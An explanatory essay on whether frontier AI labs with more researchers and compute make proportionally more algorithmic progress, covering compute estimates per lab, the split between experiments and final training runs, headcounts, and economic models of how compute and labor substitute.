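# Why frontier AI labs with more researchers and compute may not make proportionally more algorithmic progress

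## What is being compared, and why proportional output might be expected

Frontier AI labs are the companies and divisions that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the largest of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each pays for researchers, who look for better ways to build models, and for compute, the chips and running time they use to test their ideas. Some labs have far more of one or both than others. If one lab has twice as many researchers or twice as much compute as another, should its algorithms improve twice as fast?

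Frontier AI labs' visible results do not track their staff or hardware very closely, although most people would probably expect a lab with twice the researchers and compute to make about twice the algorithmic progress. Whether this is a puzzle depends on what counts as progress, which compute is being compared, and what "twice" means.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

With a fixed training method, using more arithmetic operations generally produces a better model. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose an old method needs 3,000 chips running for a month to reach some test score, and a new method needs 1,000, which is a threefold gain. If the lab then runs the new method for a month on 30,000 chips, ten times its original hardware, it gets a model that would have taken 90,000 chips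 with the old method. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, has grown thirtyfold, while its physical compute has grown tenfold.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a newsletter essay, the research group Epoch AI used that gap to estimate an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. The training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

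Nobody knows the overall rate of algorithmic progress well. Published estimates, with their error bars, run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and the essay's best guess is about ten, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At ten times a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs do not look that different. Epoch AI gives much of the credit to data, since labs once trained on raw web text and now train on heavily processed, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. "Algorithmic progress" is therefore a slightly inaccurate name for something a lab can partly buy from data suppliers. A lab can also make gains by using existing models. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities at 3% of the training compute,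 but only because BERT already existed. Gains can also vary with scale, so a method that saves two thirds of the compute in a small run may save more in a large one, or nothing.

These estimates are hard to use for comparing labs because they describe the whole field. At least one of the main statistical models assumes that every lab's software is equally good at any given date. Epoch AI concedes that this is false, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the model's. An outsider also can't infer a lab's algorithmic progress from its models' scores. A higher score can come from better algorithms or from a bigger training run, and Cunningham and colleagues find little public data on the size of training runs since 2024. Measures of research activity don't solve this problem either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists lines of code changed and experiments,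 alongside a capability score, as outputs of the company's own research, but a lab could double the code it changes and the experiments it runs without its models needing any less compute.

### Where the compute goes, and how an idea gets through

Labs use compute for three purposes. Some of it runs finished models to answer users' questions. Some goes into final training runs, which produce the models a lab releases. The rest is experiment compute, which is used for trial runs at many sizes, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Final runs and experiments together make up research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, which leaves about nine-tenths for experiments.

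The compute a lab uses for experiments bears most directly on finding better algorithms, and total compute is a poor guide to how much that is. A lab with 100 units of compute might use 30 to serve users, 10 for final training runs and 60 for experiments. A rival with 200 units might use 130 to serve users and 20 for final runs, leaving only 50 for experiments. These categories overlap somewhat, since a final run also teaches a lab how its methods behave at full size. AI agents that write code for researchers now use R&D compute too. Cunningham and colleagues treat that use separately because it does the work of a researcher and doesn't test anything by itself, and they found no data on how large it is.

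Following one idea through a lab shows where people contribute. A researcher notices that a model loses track of long documents and thinks that a change to its architecture would help. So far, this has taken some of the researcher's time and almost no compute. The researcher then writes the change into the lab's code and trains two small models, one with it and one without. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that coding time is usually the bottleneck for experiments of this size. Most bugs also surface at this stage, when mistakes waste little compute. One interviewee thought that a lab would gain a good deal just by avoiding subtler errors, such as running an experiment and realizing from the results that the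 question was misguided.

If an idea improves a small model, it still has to be tested at larger sizes, where chips become the limiting resource. Each test uses more hardware for longer and has to wait in a queue; one interviewee told Forethought that there was already a backlog of jobs. A team can test at several sizes and extrapolate the trend, but the extrapolation can be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing lots of ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, one of Forethought's interviewees pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have dropped it.

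An idea that holds up goes into the runs that prepare for the final one, which Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending calls "derisking runs". The final run follows, and then the model is released to users. Every stage needs people to read the results and choose the few ideas that deserve a big test, but larger tests need far more compute for each day of a researcher's work. If a lab doubles only its researchers, it can run twice as many tests that take three days to code and an hour on eight chips, but not twice as many that take a day to set up and three weeks on a large part of the cluster.

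### Three meanings of "proportional"

A lab's progress could be proportional to its number of researchers, to its compute, or to the two together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to find out, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. A better but more expensive test would give teams randomized amounts of each.

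The case for headcount is that ideas come from people, and a lab has more promising directions than staff to pursue them. If researchers mostly work on separate problems with small experiments, a second hundred of them should find about as much as the first hundred did. Researchers interviewed by Forethought seem to doubt that this holds for very large increases in labor. Forethought asked them to imagine replacing every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labor in total, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. They guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. The sample was only five people from the interviewers' own networks, and their answers are guesses about a strange scenario. Still, Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress, so pessimism about AI is unlikely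 to explain the low numbers.

More compute might be expected to produce proportionally more progress because machine learning is empirical. Nobody can tell whether a change will help without running experiments, experiments need chips, and a lab with a backlog could clear it twice as fast with twice as many chips. The imaginary sceptic in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues along these lines, and adds that past a certain point the number of AI systems coding the experiments makes no difference. The gains may be less than proportional, though, because some experiments are more valuable than others. One of the five interviewees suspected that a small number of experiments yield most of the value. If a lab is good at choosing experiments, it already runs those, and extra chips go to the next best.

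Proportional output seems most likely when a lab doubles both its researchers and its compute. A second copy of the lab, with as many chips and equally good people, should produce as much as the original. But it may well make the same discoveries, which would count only once toward total progress.

These expectations cannot all be right. If doubling the researchers doubled progress, and doubling the compute doubled it again, a lab with twice as much of both would progress four times as fast. If doubling both only doubles progress, and both are useful, then doubling one alone must less than double it. In the simple case where researchers and compute count equally, doubling one would multiply progress by about 1.4 (the square root of two). So a lab with twice its rival's staff and the same compute should make less than twice the progress, even if nobody there duplicates anyone's work.

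"Twice as fast" is also a demanding standard, because efficiency gains multiply. If one lab's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a lab that improves twice as fast triples its efficiency twice a year, for a ninefold gain. After three years, the first lab has gained 27-fold and the second 729-fold, a gap that would be hard to miss between two frontier labs.

A weaker form of proportionality would be much harder to detect. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year. Suppose, as they do for most industries, that new ideas get harder to find as the stock of old ones grows. Then a lab that always puts in twice its rival's effort ends up with algorithms twice as efficient, and keeps that lead without widening it. At threefold growth a year, a twofold lead amounts to seven or eight months of progress,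 or less if the smaller lab can pick up the larger one's discoveries.

This question has become more pressing because labs are adding AI agents to their research workforce. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labor, and according to Fortune (2026) the company is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If labor drives progress, AI that improves its own algorithms could bring about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates without any additional hardware. If experiments limit progress, they will limit what the agents can add too. Henry Josephson, in a guest essay for Epoch AI, considers it a key crux whether the important improvements carry over from small models to larger ones. Limits on chips raise the same issue. A lab that cannot get enough chips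 has to train smaller models whatever its researchers do, but its research slows only to the extent that extra people or agents cannot make up for the experiments it is unable to run.

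## Staff, total compute and experiment compute at each lab

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and Google DeepMind probably had slightly fewer. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five labs and counts all the compute they use for research, training and serving users. The 2024 figures come from its accompanying methodology. The table gives median estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

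| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

OpenAI had about 0.10 million at the end of 2023, so its compute grew roughly seventeenfold in two years. The differences between labs are much smaller. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which had the least of the five. The interval for DeepMind alone spans a factor of 2.5, nearly as large as the gap between the top and bottom of the table. OpenAI was almost certainly ahead of Anthropic, but the chance that it was ahead of DeepMind is close to 50%.

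Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts other chips to H100 equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform by the H100's peak, so a TPUv7, one of Google's own chips, counts as about 2.3 H100s. This comparison uses on-paper peaks and leaves out differences in memory and software. Epoch AI expects it to be most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. The estimates also don't account for idle chips.

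### From power and money to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported electrical power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 draws about 1,275 watts and the newer GB200 about 1,833, but a GB200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. The GB200 therefore needs a little over half the power for the same amount of compute, which is why OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its compute roughly quadrupled.

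If OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, its earliest figure, 0.2 gigawatts, could be off by up to 25% in either direction, while the 2025 figure would be off by less than 3%. Epoch AI also puts a 10% chance on OpenAI's numbers including cooling and other building overheads, in which case the computers used less power than the figures suggest.

OpenAI's cloud spending can be used to check the power-based estimates of its compute. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of 2025 by the going price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at about 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more, since a year's spending doesn't directly show how much capacity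 a company had on December 31.

The evidence on Anthropic is more second-hand. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about three-quarters of its own. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, but other evidence makes the figure plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s by then, not counting anything Anthropic rented elsewhere. Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a lower ratio, since it was $6.8 billion for 2025, only 42% of OpenAI's. The two ratios could both be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its chips were cheaper to rent.

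SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips stood in two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has disclosed a good deal about them. The main doubt is whether a second batch of 110,000 chips had begun to come online before the end of the year. (Epoch AI's methodology has a median of 635,000 for SpaceXAI where the launch article has 615,000, a small difference next to the other errors here.)

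These totals are inconsistent about which compute for serving models they include. The estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including it might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Anthropic's total includes the chips on which cloud companies serve its models, because Anthropic pays for them. This difference matters for the ranking in the table but hardly for research, because a lab can't readily move its experiments onto chips that another company uses to serve customers.

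### Why Google's fleet is not DeepMind's budget

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was nearly three times the compute OpenAI used, almost all of which OpenAI rented from cloud companies. But DeepMind could not use all of Google's chips, and excluding the ones it couldn't use removes most of its apparent threefold advantage over OpenAI. Treating Google's whole fleet as DeepMind's would therefore make it seem puzzling that DeepMind's models weren't far ahead.

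First, some of the chips were not yet running. Chip makers record a sale before the buyer has installed the hardware, and Google's fleet is growing so fast that a delay of a few months makes a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the fleet was operational, which leaves about 3.4 million.

Alphabet's chief financial officer said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, without specifying whether this meant power, money or computing capacity. Google Cloud rents chips to outside firms, including Anthropic, so some of Google's chips also appear in Anthropic's row of the table. Google Cloud also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers, and Epoch AI counts that as DeepMind compute. The amount has to be inferred. Epoch AI ranks Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI in sales of AI to businesses, and Anthropic probably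 used less than a million H100-equivalents to serve all its customers. Business use of Gemini therefore probably also took less than a million of Google Cloud's 1.6 to 2 million. The central guess is 35% of Google Cloud's compute, with a range of 20% to 61%.

Google uses the other half of the fleet itself, for DeepMind's research and training, the Gemini chatbot and the AI-written summaries in Google Search, as well as for advertising, translation, maps and autonomous driving. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models get 57% of this half, with a range of 40% to 81%, and calls this perhaps the most uncertain number in the calculation. Half of 35% plus half of 57% is 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million gives the median of about 1.58 million.

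DeepMind's estimated share of Google's whole running fleet is 32% to 67%. At the low end, DeepMind would have had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the median estimate for Anthropic. At the high end, it would have had 2.3 million, more than the top of the interval for OpenAI. The estimate is uncertain mainly because Google has not disclosed how it divides its chips internally. Uncertainty about the size of the fleet widens the range of possible chip counts further.

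Two pieces of evidence suggest a fairly high share. Alphabet's expenses in a category that consists mostly of shared AI research and development were $16.76 billion in 2025, compared with $19 billion of R&D expenses at OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement, because DeepMind's training would fall entirely in the internal half and so take up 80% of it. The chatbot and search summaries would also need part of that half, leaving very little for the advertising systems that bring in much of Google's revenue. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the two companies are measuring different things.

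No split between cloud and internal use is available for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI applies the 2025 share with a wider range and calls the result "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's small lead over OpenAI in the 2024 column is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

The same difficulty arises with Meta, on a smaller scale. At the end of 2025 it owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used, and about 1.7 million of them were running. Meta uses many of them to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assigns a little over half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, based on analysts' estimates and Meta's shift towards frontier AI during 2025. It also adds about 90,000 that Meta may have been renting.

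### Changes during 2026

Labs and their parent companies also rent compute from one another. SpaceX's two Memphis sites had reached about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but Anthropic had rented all of the older site and part of the newer one. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million. Google has an enormous fleet of its own but agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s.

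More recent comparisons mostly rely on spending figures. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and that its spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. But the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026) reported from Anthropic's filings that the quarter's bill included $5 billion of short-term commitments, priced well above multi-year contracts. Anthropic's compute has therefore probably grown less than its spending. Even so, comparing the labs' late-2026 models using the chips they had at the end of 2025 could put OpenAI and Anthropic in the wrong order.

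### How much is left for experiments

The best breakdown of a lab's total compute is for OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $3 billion on training compute, $2 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. R&D therefore accounted for $5 billion of the almost $7 billion total.

The research figure depends on a guess about accounting. The reports put OpenAI's research compute at $1 billion, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending in 2024. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, actual spending would be $3 billion, and R&D would come to $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI combines "training" and "research" because nobody outside OpenAI knows where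 the company drew the line between them.

Epoch AI estimated the one-tenth share for final training runs, roughly $0.5 billion, by adding up the training costs of the models that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably by far the most expensive. Its run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. Errors in the smaller models' costs would change the overall picture only if Epoch had badly underestimated most of them. Around $4.5 billion remains for experiments.

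Experiments account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending. Denain and Wu point out that a final training run keeps its chips busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If chips did half as much useful work per dollar on experiments as on final runs, experiments that took 90% of the spending would account for about 82% of the operations.

Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI's pattern held at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with just under 10% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the training cost of a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's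 share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing them.

Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share of R&D compute spent on final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally. The figures suggest that it would be unusual for a lab to put most of its R&D compute into final runs. They are weaker evidence for the exact share at DeepMind or Anthropic, since OpenAI's R&D compute budget was more than twenty times as large as either Chinese company's.

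The split between research and serving users has changed more. R&D took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025, or around 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. If final runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, OpenAI's experiment compute tripled, from roughly 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 780,000 a year later. Its total compute grew four and a half times, so using that figure to predict how much its research would speed up would overstate the growth in experiment compute by a factor of 1.5.

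Anthropic seems to have used a larger share of its compute for research than OpenAI did. From figures reported shortly before the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving users, a 60% share for R&D. That share of its year-end fleet would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's lead would then be about 25% in R&D compute, compared with almost 50% in total compute. But OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute, almost twice as much as Anthropic. The same discrepancy appeared between Anthropic's power and its cloud bill. OpenAI's lead in research compute during 2025 was probably between 25% and almost 100%.

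Anthropic's split may look quite different by now. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, reports from the company's prospectus that it spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the compute was probably used for research at the earlier ratio, but at 48 cents, serving customers could plausibly account for most of the spending.

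DeepMind is harder to place, but it may rank higher on research compute than on total compute. It mostly uses chips that Google designed, and it pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company. Epoch AI thinks this brings its cost below $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, less than half of what Nvidia chips cost on the cloud. If half of Alphabet's shared AI research spending went on compute, it would pay for about a million H100-equivalents for research alone. Epoch AI considers that estimate high but of the right order of magnitude. DeepMind could therefore have had somewhat less total compute than OpenAI but somewhat more for R&D.

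### Counting the researchers

The number of researchers at each lab is even less certain than the compute. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database built from company statements and press reports, counts all full-time permanent staff. Its figures for OpenAI cover the whole company, including people in finance, law, sales and support. Its figures for Google cover DeepMind, whose lawyers and salespeople may be employed elsewhere in Google, so the same number of employees would mean more researchers at DeepMind than at OpenAI. However, some people who work on AI at Google are outside DeepMind, and DeepMind also does a good deal of research unrelated to frontier models.

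Epoch AI (2025) reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each grown to thousands of employees but still had far fewer than DeepMind. Exact recent headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic are scarce, so Epoch AI had to calculate their revenue per employee by extending old counts at the growth rate of the previous six months.

Total headcount is also becoming a worse guide to research staff. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 18% to 28% of job openings at OpenAI within a year, and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Many of these jobs are technical but involve helping customers use AI. A lab hiring this way could double its total staff while its research staff grows by a much smaller proportion.

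Spending on staff could be used in place of headcount. MiniMax spent about three dollars on R&D compute for every dollar on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about two and a half in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute, which leaves about $11 billion for researchers, data and everything else. These figures show what a lab spends its money on, but a lab that pays each researcher twice as much will look as if it has twice as many.

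### Experiment compute per researcher

Akash Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put OpenAI's staff in 2023 at 770 and Anthropic's at 300. OpenAI had an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If it used 66% of them for experiments, the same share as in its 2024 spending, that was about 68,000. If 40% of the staff, or about 310 people, were researchers, each had an average of about 220 H100-equivalents for experiments.

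Every step of this is uncertain:

- OpenAI's total compute could have been anywhere from 75,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of the rounding in the power figure.
- The share for experiments might have been 55% or 80%, since the 2024 split may not apply to 2023.
- Researchers might have made up a quarter of the staff or two-thirds, depending on whether engineers who build training systems count. That is between about 190 and 510 people.

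If all three errors push the estimate in the same direction, it could be as low as 80 H100-equivalents per researcher or as high as 540. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, so a range of about 120 to 400 is more reasonable if the three are independent. The number of researchers is the largest source of uncertainty, so better data on chips would narrow the range only a little.

On these assumptions, OpenAI's experiment compute at the end of 2025 was more than eleven times its 2023 level. To keep the average per researcher at 220, OpenAI would have needed about 3,500 researchers, or nearly 9,000 employees with the same mix of jobs. With 4,000 employees and the same mix, the average would have more than doubled to about 490. Many of OpenAI's openings are now in sales, so researchers are probably a smaller share of staff than before, which would make the average even higher.

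Experiment compute per researcher can't be estimated as carefully for DeepMind as for OpenAI, but it was probably lower at DeepMind, unless DeepMind's true share of Google's fleet was near the top of its estimated range. DeepMind had more staff, a larger proportion of them probably did research, and its R&D compute was likely similar to OpenAI's. Counting only the people who work on Gemini would narrow the gap and could reverse it.

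Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "by far the greatest compute per researcher". As Epoch AI notes, he didn't define "compute" or "researcher". The compute might exclude full-sized training runs and serving users, and Meta might count only a small group as researchers. A lab can raise this ratio by buying chips or by hiring fewer people, which would affect its research very differently.

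## How researchers and compute combine to produce research

Whether a lab should want more compute per researcher depends on how well compute and researchers can replace each other. If a careful researcher learns from one experiment what a careless one learns from five, a lab that is short of compute can make up for it by hiring. But extra researchers will mostly wait for compute if every good idea eventually needs a large test run.

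Growth economists have a standard equation for how fast a technology improves, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI labs:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of a lab's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is research compute, the compute a lab has for experiments, and L is the labor of its researchers. The function F combines K and L into research effort, and θ is a constant for overall productivity.

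The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, the same research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find and the percentage shrinks. With φ at 0.5, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as good gets half the yearly percentage improvement it got before from the same effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

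The exponent λ, which is at most 1, is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, a lab loses some of the extra effort because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. For example, if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast.

A constant λ can't be right at every scale, because it would imply that a lab could progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In AI research, parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, and researchers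 need to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Trammell therefore proposes that a field can absorb only so much effort at once, and that this limit rises as its tools for coordinating work improve. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past. A constant λ is probably accurate enough for comparing labs whose staffs differ by a factor of two or three, but much less so for predicting the progress of a lab that adds a million AI agents.

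### Substitutes, complements and the case between them

Most of the disagreement is about F. Economists usually give it this form:

F(K, L) = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and ρ is σ rewritten for use in the formula.

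If σ is above 1 (so ρ is positive), compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative), they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other can help. If σ is 0, they are perfect complements, like vans and drivers. A delivery company with all ten of its vans on the road gains nothing from an eleventh driver.

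The Cobb-Douglas case lies between the two. Here σ is 1 and the formula simplifies to F = K^γ · L^(1 − γ). More of either input always increases research effort, with no ceiling, but each addition helps less than the one before. With equal weights, both exponents are 0.5, so cutting a lab's compute to a fifth divides its research effort by 2.2 (the square root of five), and doubling only its researchers multiplies its effort by 1.41. If λ is 1, the pace of progress changes by the same factors. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.19 times as fast, and cutting compute to a fifth divides the pace by only 1.5.

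That last number comes from applying the parallelization penalty to compute as well as researchers, which is debatable because chips duplicate work only when researchers assign them duplicate work. Applying the penalty to researchers alone leaves the 1.19 unchanged but brings the slowdown from losing compute back to 2.2-fold.

Giving researchers and compute equal weights is only a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of about two-thirds because they guess that it accounts for 59% to 75% of a lab's combined spending on compute and researchers. Spending can indicate the weights because, if an extra dollar of compute produced more research than an extra dollar of salary, a sensible lab would move money from salaries to compute until the two were equal. Cunningham and colleagues show that at that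 point, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab adds 1% of that input. If the lab misjudges how much research each input produces, the shares still reflect what its managers believe.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated a lower weight for compute, about 0.4, based on guesses and some poll answers suggesting that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower. With this weight, doubling the researchers multiplies research effort by 1.52, compared with 1.26 for a weight of two-thirds. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because labs can't hire good researchers as freely as they can rent chips, so another researcher is worth more than the share of spending implies.

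These figures describe how much faster a lab improves just after it hires. In the long run, a lab that always puts in m times its rival's effort keeps a constant lead, and its algorithms are m^(λ/(1 − φ)) times as efficient as its rival's if neither lab learns from the other. In the threefold-growth calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, that exponent is 1, so a lab with twice the researchers and the same compute would have algorithms 1.41 times as efficient, a lead of slightly under four months of progress. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, the lead shrinks to two and a half months. The exponent could also be higher. Tadepalli lists published estimates for several fields, including one of 1.9 for language models, which would lengthen the four-month lead to about seven months.

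### The ceiling when compute is fixed

If the inputs are complements, adding labor alone can speed up a lab's research only to a limit. When K stays at today's level and L grows without limit, the term with L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative. If both inputs are measured so that today's amounts equal 1, F then approaches γ^(1/ρ). With γ at one half and ρ at −0.4, this limit is 2^2.5, so research could be at most about 6 times as fast as today, however many researchers the lab added and however clever they were. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's speed.

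The table gives research effort relative to today for a lab that adds researchers but no compute, with equal weights.

| Researchers, relative to today | σ = 2 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 270 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
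| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Doubling the researchers has almost the same effect in every column. σ starts to matter at around ten times as many researchers and is decisive at a thousand times. When one lab has twice the staff of another, the weight on compute makes more difference than σ does, unless σ is close to 0. At σ = 0.1, doubling the researchers would add only 8% to research output. Someone could therefore be quite wrong about σ and still predict the output of today's labs fairly well, as long as neither input is so scarce that adding more of the other no longer helps.

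The ceilings depend heavily on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, they fall from 6 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6. These ceilings apply to effort, so a parallelization penalty lowers the maximum speed of progress further. With λ at 0.5, 32 times the effort makes progress less than 6 times as fast. If the weights are equal, a lab that keeps the same number of researchers and buys unlimited compute faces the same ceiling.

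The debate about σ has mostly been about a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed while AI labor multiplies. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for one from the equation. If σ is above 1, φ + λ need only exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ itself has to exceed 1, which they find fairly implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a two-thirds weight on compute then divides their estimates of the returns to research by three, which puts all of the central estimates below the threshold.

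### Does evidence from factories apply?

When the argument began, nobody had measured σ for AI research, so Epoch AI researchers borrowed an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, made in 2014 by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. The Epoch researchers argued that complementarity this strong would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of 5 or 6. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labor markets in developing countries, cites a later range of 0.5 to 0.7 from the same two economists and warns that it covers traditional capital, not AI. A σ of 0.5 would lower the ceiling to 2.

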